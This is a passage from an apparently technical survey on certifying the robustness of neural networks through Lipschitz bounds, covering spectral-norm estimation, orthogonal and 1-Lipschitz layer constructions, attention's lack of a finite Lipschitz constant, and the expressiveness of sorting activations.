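| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 195,633 (35.5%) | 52,546 (66%) | 65,464 (63%) |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method took 26 minutes and 5.4 gigabytes of memory, while LipDiff took more than eight hours and 117 gigabytes.

The improvement in these results must come from training, so they do not show that the method estimates the Lipschitz constant of a given network more accurately. Each column describes differently trained networks, and multiplying the layers' values of √τ gives, at best, the product bound. The paper presents a theorem that this product equals the LipSDP bound, but that cannot be true in general, because in the two-neuron example LipSDP gives 3 and the product bound is 5.1.

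The random test also weakens the guarantee. Suppose τ = 1 and a layer of width 1,000 stretches one direction by a factor of 1.1 and shrinks all the others to zero. The condition fails only for vectors close to that one direction, and a random ten-dimensional subspace will almost certainly contain none of them. Abdeen and colleagues claim their bound is valid "with high probability", which is too weak for a Lipschitz certificate. Computing each layer's spectral norm in full after training would give a proven bound.

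Even a proven Lipschitz bound of 65,464 would be of little use for ResNet-18, because certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 13,000 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Kuang and colleagues made the product bound itself part of the training objective. In the version of their paper from March 2026, they added the product of the layers' norms, multiplied by 0.01, to the usual loss. They then compared the bound with the largest ratio they could find between output distance and input distance, taking the best of twenty searches that started from training examples. The results on MNIST were:

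| | Product bound | Lower bound from search | Ratio | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 187 | 59 | 3.18 | 1.70% |
| With the penalty | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 1.41% |

The upper bound on the penalised network's Lipschitz constant is at most about 10% too high. The true constant is at most a tenth of the unpenalised network's, because its upper bound is a tenth of the other network's lower bound. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes a margin of 4.0 with the penalty and 132 without it. An attack of that size raised the error to 4.9% with the penalty and 13% without it.

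The penalty makes the bound tighter because it acts only on the largest singular value of each matrix. Training can raise the smaller ones without increasing the penalty, and Kuang and colleagues found that the singular values did gather near the maximum. A matrix whose singular values are all equal stretches every direction by the same factor, so the next layer cannot undo the stretching in any direction. Orthogonal layers have this property from the start because their singular values are all exactly 1.

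Kuang and colleagues compared the resulting global bound, 5.69, with local bounds that Xu and Sivaranjani had computed for a different MNIST network of similar accuracy. The global bound was about the same size as the local bounds for a radius of 1/256, and about a tenth of those for a radius of 1/2. This fits the earlier finding of Tsuzuku and colleagues that training for large margins removed most of the looseness of their computed bound.

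The evidence so far comes from small problems. The March experiments used MNIST and Iris, a dataset of four measurements from each of 150 flowers. A later version of the paper adjusts the penalty automatically until the bound meets a chosen target, but its MNIST classifiers still have only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Neither set of experiments shows whether the product bound can be made this tight in a deep image network.

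### Can a computed bound be trusted?

The product bound is valid only if no layer's spectral norm is underestimated. The usual way to estimate a spectral norm is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW and rescales the result to length 1. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv is the estimate. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies power iteration during training to networks that encode data for transmission.

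Stopping early underestimates the spectral norm because W cannot stretch any vector of length 1 by more than that norm. For example, let W = diag(3, 1), which has spectral norm 3, and start with v = (0.1, 0.995). The first estimate is 1.04, and it rises to 2.14 after one step and 2.98 after two. Small errors also multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 5% too low, the product is 40% too low and the claimed radius is 67% too large.

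For this reason, Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, then does the same to each new matrix. Every step squares the singular values, so after k steps the largest one is the original spectral norm raised to the power 2ᵏ. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never less than its largest singular value, so the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm after k steps is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For diag(3, 1), the bounds are 3.16 at the start, 3.009 after one step and 3.00006 after two. In exact arithmetic, stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary but still valid.

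Errors in the program can be more serious than stopping power iteration early. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) audited the GloRo program and exposed false certificates on MNIST. They found a flaw in how the program rescales the vector during power iteration, which made it underestimate the Lipschitz constant when a network's weights were small. A safeguard against division by zero can cause this kind of error. If a program adds a tiny constant to the vector's length before dividing by it, a very short vector comes out with length less than 1, and the stretch measured from it is too small.

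Tobler and colleagues concluded that the program was adequate for training but that a separate, verified program should issue the certificates. They wrote one and formally proved it correct. It uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its own calculations.

The classifier itself still makes rounding errors, which the Lipschitz bound does not limit because it describes the network in exact arithmetic. Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, often float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. In float32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

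The slack in a Lipschitz certificate does not always absorb floating-point errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples in which a verified program certified test images at radius 0.3, but the same networks, running in float32, assigned a different class to other images within that distance.

A certificate can allow for rounding if someone can prove a limit on its effect. Suppose rounding changes the gap between any two logits by at most e. The gap may be overstated by e at the original input and understated by e at the perturbed one, so the safe radius becomes

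(M − 2e) / (√2 · L).

With M = 0.7 and e = 0.0001, the radius shrinks by only 0.03%. With e = 0.35, nothing is left to certify.

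## How can a network be built so that its Lipschitz constant is known?

Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that no layer can make a change in its input larger. The product bound is then at most 1 whatever the trained weights are, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The network's true constant may be below 1, but the certificate doesn't require computing it.

Fixing the bound at 1 does not in itself reduce the certified radius, which depends only on the ratio of the margin to the bound. Dividing each weight matrix of a ReLU network by its spectral norm, and scaling the biases to match, changes the margin and the bound by the same factor. This division therefore doesn't improve the certificate of a network that has already been trained. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, argue that the constraint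 has to act during training, so that the optimiser can search for weights that satisfy it and still fit the data.

### Why designers want orthogonal layers

A network of 1-Lipschitz layers can still have a loose bound. Halving each of the ten alternating matrices in the earlier example makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, but the product bound is still 1024 times the true Lipschitz constant.

If a layer's weight matrix W is orthogonal, meaning WᵀW = I, then ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖² for every v. A chain of such layers therefore preserves length too, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is the exact Lipschitz constant of the chain. The activation functions between the layers can still shorten vectors, as ReLU does, so many designs replace ReLU with functions that preserve length.

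Orthogonality also helps training by keeping the gradient from shrinking. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by Wᵀ at each layer. A 1-Lipschitz layer can't lengthen the gradient and usually shortens it. If each of 30 layers keeps 90% of the gradient's length, about 4% is left at the first layer. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation. A square orthogonal layer passes the gradient back at full length. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve the length of every input, but it can preserve the gradient's length if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1.

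### A penalty on the weights

The simplest way to encourage orthogonality is to add a term to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. In terms of the singular values σᵢ of W, this is (β/2) Σ (σᵢ² − 1)², which is zero only when every singular value is 1.

A penalty does not guarantee that the singular values are exactly 1, because the classification loss can push them away from 1. Suppose that β = 1 and that the classification loss falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in one singular value. Training then settles where the two slopes cancel, at a singular value of about 1.11. Twenty such layers could stretch a change by a factor of about 7.6, so a certified radius computed with L = 1 could be up to 7.6 times too large. A network trained this way has a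 valid certificate only if someone bounds each layer's norm from above after training, for example by Gram iteration.

Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the penalty alone, with the right step size, is the same as a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, the Björck iteration:

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. Enough steps after each weight update would make W orthogonal to any desired accuracy, but that takes a lot of computation, so methods that rely on a penalty take only a few steps and keep W close to orthogonal.

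### Building the constraint into the weights

A parameterised layer has a free matrix θ, which the optimiser can change in any way, and computes its weight matrix W from θ by a formula that always gives a 1-Lipschitz result. Gradients flow through the formula to θ. After training, the program can usually compute W once and store it, so that the layer runs as fast as an ordinary one. These are the main formulas for dense layers, with S = θ − θᵀ:

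| Method | Weight matrix W | Singular values of W |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ / ‖θ‖₂ | largest is 1 |
| Björck iteration | repeat A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)), starting from θ / ‖θ‖₂ | approach 1 from below |
| Matrix exponential | exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + … | all 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ | all 1 |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | all 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | θD, with D a diagonal matrix defined below | at most 1 |

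Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image generators, controls only the largest singular value, so the others can shrink. Li and colleagues give an example in which training maximises 2a + b over matrices diag(a, b) with spectral norm at most 1. The optimum is a = b = 1, but repeatedly taking a gradient step and then dividing the matrix by its spectral norm converges to a = 1, b = 0.5. In their experiments, they put the division inside the network, which removes this fault, but training still drove many singular values of a convolutional layer towards zero.

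The Björck iteration raises all the singular values to 1, provided that none starts at zero. Stopping it early is safe in exact arithmetic, because the absolute value of σ(3 − σ²)/2 never exceeds 1 for σ between 0 and 2. An unfinished iteration therefore gives a layer that shrinks some directions slightly but stretches none, even if power iteration has underestimated ‖θ‖₂ by as much as half. Li and colleagues run 20 steps. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) reports that three steps are often enough during training, with more, such as 15, afterwards.

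The matrix exponential and the Cayley transform both start from a skew-symmetric matrix S, meaning that Sᵀ = −S. The matrix exp(S) is orthogonal because exp(S)ᵀ exp(S) = exp(−S) exp(S) = I.

The proof for the Cayley transform has two steps. The inverse of I + S must exist. If (I + S)v = 0, then Sv = −v, so vᵀSv = −‖v‖². But vᵀSv is a single number and equals its own transpose, vᵀSᵀv = −vᵀSv, so it is zero. Hence v = 0, and I + S is invertible. Now let Q = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹. Transposing changes the sign of S and reverses the order, so

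QᵀQ = (I − S)⁻¹(I + S)(I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, because (I + S)(I − S) and (I − S)(I + S) both equal I − S². Swapping them puts each factor next to its inverse, so QᵀQ = I.

In two dimensions, S has one free number t, and both formulas give rotations. The exponential rotates by t radians. With t = 0.5, the Cayley transform gives a matrix with entries 0.6 and ±0.8, whose rows have length 1.

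*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) explains the exponential and the Cayley transform as two ways of following the same motion. A point x that moves with velocity Sx always moves at right angles to its position vector, so its distance from the origin stays constant. The exponential computes this motion exactly. The Cayley transform approximates it in one step, using the velocity at the average of the starting and finishing positions. The simplest step, from x to x + Sx, doesn't work because it lengthens x whenever Sx is not zero.

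The exponential is an infinite series, so a program has to truncate it. For a rotation by one radian, stopping after the S²/2 term gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 12%. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), which Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, use a truncated series and a bound on its error. Prach and Lampert note that it takes many terms to make the error small.

**Block reflectors.** BRO, from a 2025 paper by Lai and colleagues, builds an orthogonal weight matrix W = I − 2P without a series or the inverse of a full-sized matrix. Here P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows. P projects onto the space spanned by the columns of θ, so P² = P and Pᵀ = P, which gives WᵀW = (I − 2P)ᵀ(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4P = I. The layer reverses the part of its input that lies in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. If θ were square and invertible, P would be the identity and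 W would always be −I, so training could not change it.

**Almost-orthogonal layers.** AOL rescales the columns of θ. The diagonal matrix D has entries

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2),

or zero if the sum is zero. Prach and Lampert prove that θD has spectral norm at most 1. Let v be any vector of length 1, let w = Dv, and write M for θᵀθ. Then

‖θDv‖² = wᵀMw ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| |wᵢ| |wⱼ| ≤ Σᵢⱼ ½|Mᵢⱼ| (wᵢ² + wⱼ²).

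The last step uses 2ab ≤ a² + b². Since M is symmetric, the two halves of the final sum are equal, and the sum is Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|) wᵢ². Substituting wᵢ² = Dᵢᵢ² vᵢ² cancels the factor Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| and leaves at most Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1.

For example, let θ have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which sum to 2 and 3, so AOL divides the columns of θ by √2 and √3. The result has singular values 1 and 0.41. If the columns were perpendicular, both singular values would be 1. Prach and Lampert argue that training therefore favours nearly orthogonal matrices without a separate penalty, because other matrices give outputs with a smaller range and so fit the data less well.

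The exponent in AOL must be −1/2. The summary of AOL in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives it as −1, which would turn the 1-by-1 matrix θ = 0.1 into a weight of 10, so the layer would not be 1-Lipschitz.

### Layers that include the activation

Ordinary deep image networks rely on residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output f(x). If f is 1-Lipschitz, the sum x + f(x) can stretch a change in x by a factor of up to 2, so the product bound for 20 such layers is about a million. Li and colleagues left residual connections out of their networks for this reason.

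The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues keeps the connection and subtracts a suitable f:

CPL(x) = x − h Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖₂²,

where σ is ReLU. Meunier and colleagues read this as a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Such a step cannot push two points apart if it isn't too long.

The inequality behind LipSDP also gives a direct proof. Let the input change by Δx, the neurons' inputs by Δv = WΔx and their outputs by Δz. Expanding the square and using ‖WᵀΔz‖ ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖Δz‖ gives

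‖Δx − hWᵀΔz‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 2h Σ Δzᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ).

Every term in the sum is non-negative for ReLU, so the output changes by no more than the input.

This layer is 1-Lipschitz but generally not orthogonal. Where all its neurons are active, it multiplies a singular direction of W with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖₂². It therefore reverses the direction that W stretches most, but maps to zero any direction for which s² is half the maximum. Meunier and colleagues suggest that this lack of orthogonality may make their certificates smaller than necessary.

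CPL also needs an accurate estimate of ‖W‖₂. Power iteration provides this estimate, with one step per training step and 100 steps before certification. An estimate 1% too low would let a layer stretch a change in its input by about 4%.

SLL layers, which Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, replace that single norm with a separate scaling for each neuron. The formula is

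SLL(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), with Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are positive numbers that the network learns. With all of them equal, T is the AOL scaling again. It takes no iteration to compute, so it cannot suffer from stopping early.

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layers (2023) place the activation between two matrices. In the simplest form, with ReLU,

y = 2Aᵀσ(Bx + b),

where the rows of the combined matrix [A B] are perpendicular and have length 1. An extended version of the Cayley transform produces such a matrix. The product bound for this layer can be as high as 2, but the ReLU inequality shows that the true constant is at most 1. Brau and colleagues print the formula without the factor 2, which makes the constant at most 1/2 and so wastes half of the allowance.

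### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. It is a linear map, so all the dense methods apply in principle, but its matrix is very large. A 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels (numbers per pixel) has only 36,864 weights, but on a 32-by-32 image its matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, or 4.3 billion entries.

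A convolution with an orthogonal kernel can still have norm greater than 1, because neighbouring windows overlap. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has Euclidean norm 1, but it stretches the constant signal 1, 1, 1, … by 41%, to √2, √2, √2, …. If a k-by-k kernel has norm 1 when reshaped into a matrix, the convolution's norm can reach k. Dividing the kernel by k therefore gives a valid bound of 1, though often a loose one.

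**The Fourier domain.** A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves and, with the right scaling, preserves its length. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with c channels acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the c numbers at that frequency by a c-by-c complex matrix. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all these matrices have spectral norm at most 1. Trockman and Kolter (2021) apply the Cayley transform to each matrix, and BRO does the same with block reflectors.

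This method needs a lot of memory. A 3-by-3 kernel with 256 channels has about 590,000 weights. On a 32-by-32 image there are 1,024 frequencies, each with a 256-by-256 matrix, for a total of about 67 million complex numbers, half of them redundant because the image is real. Converting the constrained matrices back gives kernels as large as the image, so in practice the layer stays in the Fourier domain and needs a Fourier transform and its inverse every time it runs, even after training.

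Most image networks pad the picture with zeros. Li and colleagues show that an orthogonal convolution with zero padding can only have a kernel of size 1. In one dimension, the squares of the weights that feed each output must sum to 1. At one edge of the signal, only the centre and right half of the kernel overlap it. At the other edge, only the centre and left half do, and in the middle the whole kernel does. All three sums can equal 1 only if every weight outside the centre is zero. Orthogonal designs therefore wrap the image around instead, which mixes pixels from opposite edges.

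**BCOP.** Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation, the method of Li and colleagues, builds a small kernel directly from projections. Let P be a projection matrix acting on the channels of each pixel. A kernel of size 2 with the entries P and I − P computes

Pvᵢ + (I − P)vᵢ₊₁

at position i, where vᵢ is the channel vector there. It leaves one part of each pixel's vector in place and moves the rest by one pixel. The two parts at each position are perpendicular, so the total length over the whole image stays the same. BCOP alternates such steps vertically and horizontally. A 3-by-3 kernel takes four projections and one orthogonal matrix, which the program obtains by Björck iteration.

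The rank of a projection is a whole number and can't change gradually, so gradient descent can never change it from its starting value. For one-dimensional kernels of size 3 with 64 channels, the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of 258 separate pieces. BCOP fixes the rank at half the number of channels. Li and colleagues prove that doubling the channels, which quadruples the number of parameters, then lets a single piece represent every convolution that BCOP could otherwise reach. In two dimensions, BCOP still can't represent some orthogonal convolutions.

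Other methods avoid assembling an orthogonal kernel. SOC repeatedly convolves the image with a skew-symmetric kernel and adds up the terms of the exponential series, so each extra term adds computation even after training. AOL computes one scaling factor per channel by convolving the kernel with itself. The amount of computation this takes depends on the size of the kernel but not on the size of the image.

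### Optimising on the set of orthogonal matrices

The third approach stores the orthogonal matrix X and changes the optimiser so that every update produces another orthogonal matrix. An ordinary gradient step doesn't keep the matrix orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, an update to a rotation should change only its angle, but an ordinary step also changes the lengths of the rows.

LipNeXt, the architecture of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, applies this idea to certified networks. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X, a basic update with step size α is

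X ← X exp(A), with A = −(α/2)(XᵀG − GᵀX).

A is skew-symmetric, so exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. To first order, the step reduces the loss by ‖A‖²/α, using the Frobenius norm, so the loss falls unless A is zero. In practice, the paper uses a version of Adam, which averages past gradients and adjusts the step size for each entry. The algorithm printed in the paper omits the operation that makes A skew-symmetric, although the paper's update equation includes it. Without that operation, exp(A) would generally not be orthogonal.

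An exact matrix exponential at every step would be too slow. Large networks train with small steps, however, and a short series is accurate when A is small. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms from the Frobenius norm of A:

| Norm of A | Series |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | up to A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | up to A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | up to A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | exact exponential |

When A has a norm of 0.05, cutting the series after A²/2 makes each step stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. Over ten thousand steps, this could add up to 0.2% in a single layer. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of each pass through the training data and replaces X with UVᵀ, the closest orthogonal matrix, which sets every singular value back to 1.

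LipNeXt's optimiser also averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier, which steadies training. To keep the result orthogonal, it returns to the earlier matrix, adds up the skew-symmetric updates made since then, and applies half of their sum. Averaging the two matrices directly would not preserve orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector by 29%.

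LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding errors in this format can be far larger than the error from truncating the series, so the final matrices need the same independent check as those of any other network.

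### Shifts in place of convolutions

These updates work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no version that acts directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It moves information between pixels by shifting some of the channels:

Y = RᵀS(RX).

R is an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels at each pixel. S shifts a different sixteenth of the mixed channels one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Rᵀ then reverses the mixing. A shift with wrapped edges only rearranges numbers, so the operation preserves length. If S shifted channels in only one direction, the operation would be exactly the size-2 building block of BCOP, with P projecting onto the channels that do not move.

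Each block adds a learned value at every position, applies this operation, multiplies by another orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and applies a 1-Lipschitz activation. Information moves at most one pixel per block, so distant parts of an image interact only after many blocks. At the end, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, a step that is also 1-Lipschitz.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions. They state that such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. For example, a kernel with two entries a and b multiplies the wave with frequency ω by a factor whose squared size is a² + b² + 2ab cos ω, which is the same for every frequency only if a or b is zero.

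The theorem is stated for all kernel sizes. It holds for kernels much smaller than the image, such as the usual 3-by-3 ones, but can fail for larger ones. For example, on a wrapped signal of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) has four non-zero entries and still preserves the signal's norm.

Removing the shifts lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the blocks could no longer combine neighbouring pixels. Shifting all the channels instead of a quarter of them gave 79.0%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about position.

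### Time and memory

A parameterised layer needs extra time and memory mainly during training, when the program has to recompute W after each update and keep the intermediate results for the backward pass. Li and colleagues timed one training step of the same CIFAR-10 network with different convolutions. The step took 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions, 0.113 with spectral normalisation, which controls the largest singular value, and 0.138 with BCOP, which enforces full orthogonality. BCOP took about a fifth longer than spectral normalisation.

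Meunier and colleagues measured the time for one pass through CIFAR-10:

| Network | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|
| CPL, smallest | 21.9 |
| Cayley | 30.8 |
| SOC, 10 layers | 33.4 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 52.2 |
| CPL, largest | 163 |

These networks differ in depth and width as well as in their layers, so the times are a poor measure of the layers themselves. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) compare the constructions on memory, speed and certified accuracy in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. Brau and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that the residual form of CPL and SLL improves performance. They do not name a best layer overall, because the choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the radius to be certified.

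LipNeXt's advantage is greatest at large sizes. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a version with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, a network of BRO layers with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to BRONet's complex-number arithmetic in the Fourier domain, which cannot fully use fast low-precision hardware. LiResNet, a network with 51 million parameters that relies on power iteration and a penalty, was faster at 5.3 minutes, but it had to run in float32 because its values sometimes overflowed in bfloat16.

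### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to combine information from a list of vectors called tokens. For each token, attention computes the dot products of its transformed vector with the transformed vectors of all tokens, turns these scores into positive weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

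Three tokens with one number each are enough to see why. Let them be t, a and −a, and let all the learned matrices be 1. The weights for the token t are proportional to exp(t²), exp(ta) and exp(−ta), so its output is

(t·exp(t²) + a·exp(ta) − a·exp(−ta)) / (exp(t²) + exp(ta) + exp(−ta)).

At t = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is zero. The output's slope with respect to t is (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 67 when a = 10 and 6,667 when a = 100. Changing t shifts weight between a and −a, and this moves the output more when they are further apart. Because a can be arbitrarily large, no single number bounds the slope for all inputs. Limiting the size of the tokens gives a finite bound, but in this example the bound grows with the square of that limit.

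Kim and colleagues proposed scoring two tokens by −‖(xᵢ − xⱼ)W‖² instead of by a dot product. A distant token then gets almost no weight compared with the token itself, so it cannot move the average far. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, though the bound grows with the number of tokens. To guarantee a finite constant, both tokens must be multiplied by the same matrix W. Brau and colleagues write the formula with two different matrices, which can make the slope unbounded again, because the matrices may send the same token to two points far apart, and the token may then give almost all its weight to two distant tokens.

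LipsFormer, a 2023 design, replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. It scores tokens by a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them, not their size. Layer normalisation divides each token by the spread of its entries, so it amplifies changes without limit as that spread approaches zero. LipsFormer instead only subtracts the mean. According to Brau and colleagues, such designs have so far helped more with stabilising training than with certification, and no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

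## What can a 1-Lipschitz network represent, and must it lose accuracy?

A network of 1-Lipschitz layers computes a 1-Lipschitz function, but some designs cannot compute every 1-Lipschitz function. For example, a ReLU network with norm-constrained weights and no residual connections cannot exactly compute even the absolute value. Other activations mostly remove this limit when distance is Euclidean. Some 1-Lipschitz functions separate the classes in ordinary image data by wide margins, but no theorem guarantees that training will find one that also works on new images.

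### How ReLU weakens the signal

A ReLU neuron with a negative input outputs zero, so small changes in that input have no effect on later layers. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights elsewhere, but no layer of a norm-constrained network may amplify a change. Its gradient therefore shrinks at the activations even if every weight matrix is orthogonal.

The absolute value shows how limiting the product bound to 1 can restrict a ReLU network. An ordinary network computes it with two neurons, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input weights (1, −1) and the output weights (1, 1) both have length √2, so the product bound is 2. Dividing each set of weights by √2 lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2. Its slope is only half of what the constraint allows because at least one neuron is off at every input.

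Anil and colleagues proved that no larger network of this kind solves the problem. Their theorem covers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and a 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each neuron separately and never decreases. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear.

The proof works backwards from the output. Let wᵢ be the weights of the last layer, and let sᵢ be the slope of the activation at neuron i, which lies between 0 and 1. Backpropagation starts with the vector of the wᵢ, multiplies each entry by sᵢ, and passes the result through earlier layers that cannot lengthen it. The gradient can have length 1 only if Σ wᵢ² and Σ sᵢ²wᵢ² both equal 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

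Σ (1 − sᵢ²) wᵢ² = 0.

No term is negative, so every neuron with a non-zero weight has slope 1 at almost every input. These neurons therefore add at most a constant to their input. The last two layers then act as one linear layer, and the same argument applies to the layer before. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear, so no such network computes it.

The theorem rules out representing the absolute value function exactly, but a deep ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm 1 can still come close. The first layer places the number line in a plane, so that positive and negative inputs form two arms pointing in opposite directions from zero. Each later layer rotates the plane until the negative arm has a slightly negative coordinate on one neuron while the positive arm does not. ReLU sets that coordinate to zero, which turns the negative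 arm by a small angle θ and shortens it by a factor of cos θ. A positive bias keeps the other neuron on. With N layers and θ = 180°/N, the two arms end up pointing the same way. The slope is 1 for positive inputs and −(cos θ)ᴺ for negative ones, which is −0.61 with 10 layers and −0.95 with 100. This construction therefore needs many layers to closely approximate a function with a single bend.

### Activations that sort

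GroupSort, the activation that Anil and colleagues propose, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group, so it rearranges the values without discarding any. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair. For example, MaxMin turns (1, −2, −3, 0.5) into (1, −2, 0.5, −3), which has the same length, 3.77. ReLU turns the same vector into (1, 0, 0, 0.5), which has length 1.12. A small change to the −2 changes MaxMin's output by the same amount but doesn't change ReLU's output.

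A network with one hidden layer and MaxMin activation can compute the absolute value. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. The theorem about linear networks doesn't apply, because MaxMin acts on pairs of neurons.

Anil and colleagues also showed why sorting works well with orthogonal layers. If a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function.

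To measure what different activations can express, they trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximise the difference between the average output on a sphere of radius 1 and the output at its centre. The largest difference a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is 1, which a cone attains. FullSort, in the table below, sorts a whole layer as one group.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
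|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra layers helped ReLU only slightly. FullSort did best on this task, but Anil and colleagues found it often harder to train than MaxMin.

The loss also appears in real classifiers. In networks trained on MNIST with a Lipschitz bound of 10, the ReLU network's greatest sensitivity on the training images was closer to 8, while the GroupSort network's was much nearer to 10. Up to about 10% of the ReLU network's neurons were active for every training image, so they preserved the gradient but added no non-linearity.

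### Which functions MaxMin networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem allows any ℓp distance between inputs, including Euclidean distance, but it constrains the hidden layers by the ∞-norm of each weight matrix. This norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and it equals the matrix's Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ distance. For Euclidean inputs, the rows of the first matrix must instead have Euclidean length at most 1.

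The proof needs two properties. First, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some network must take those values at those points. A linear function can do this. Second, for any two networks f and g, there must be networks that compute max(f, g) and min(f, g). Running f and g side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs gives both.

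Take a target function t and a tolerance ε. Fix a point x, and for each other point y choose a network that equals t at both x and y. This network is below t + ε in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole set, so the minimum of the corresponding networks is below t + ε everywhere and still equals t at x. Repeating this for enough points x and taking the maximum of the results gives a network within ε of t everywhere.

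Running two networks side by side can break a spectral-norm constraint. To send one number x to both networks, the first layer needs the column (1, 1), which has ∞-norm 1 but spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. They found no counterexample in their experiments.

### Residual connections and learned activations

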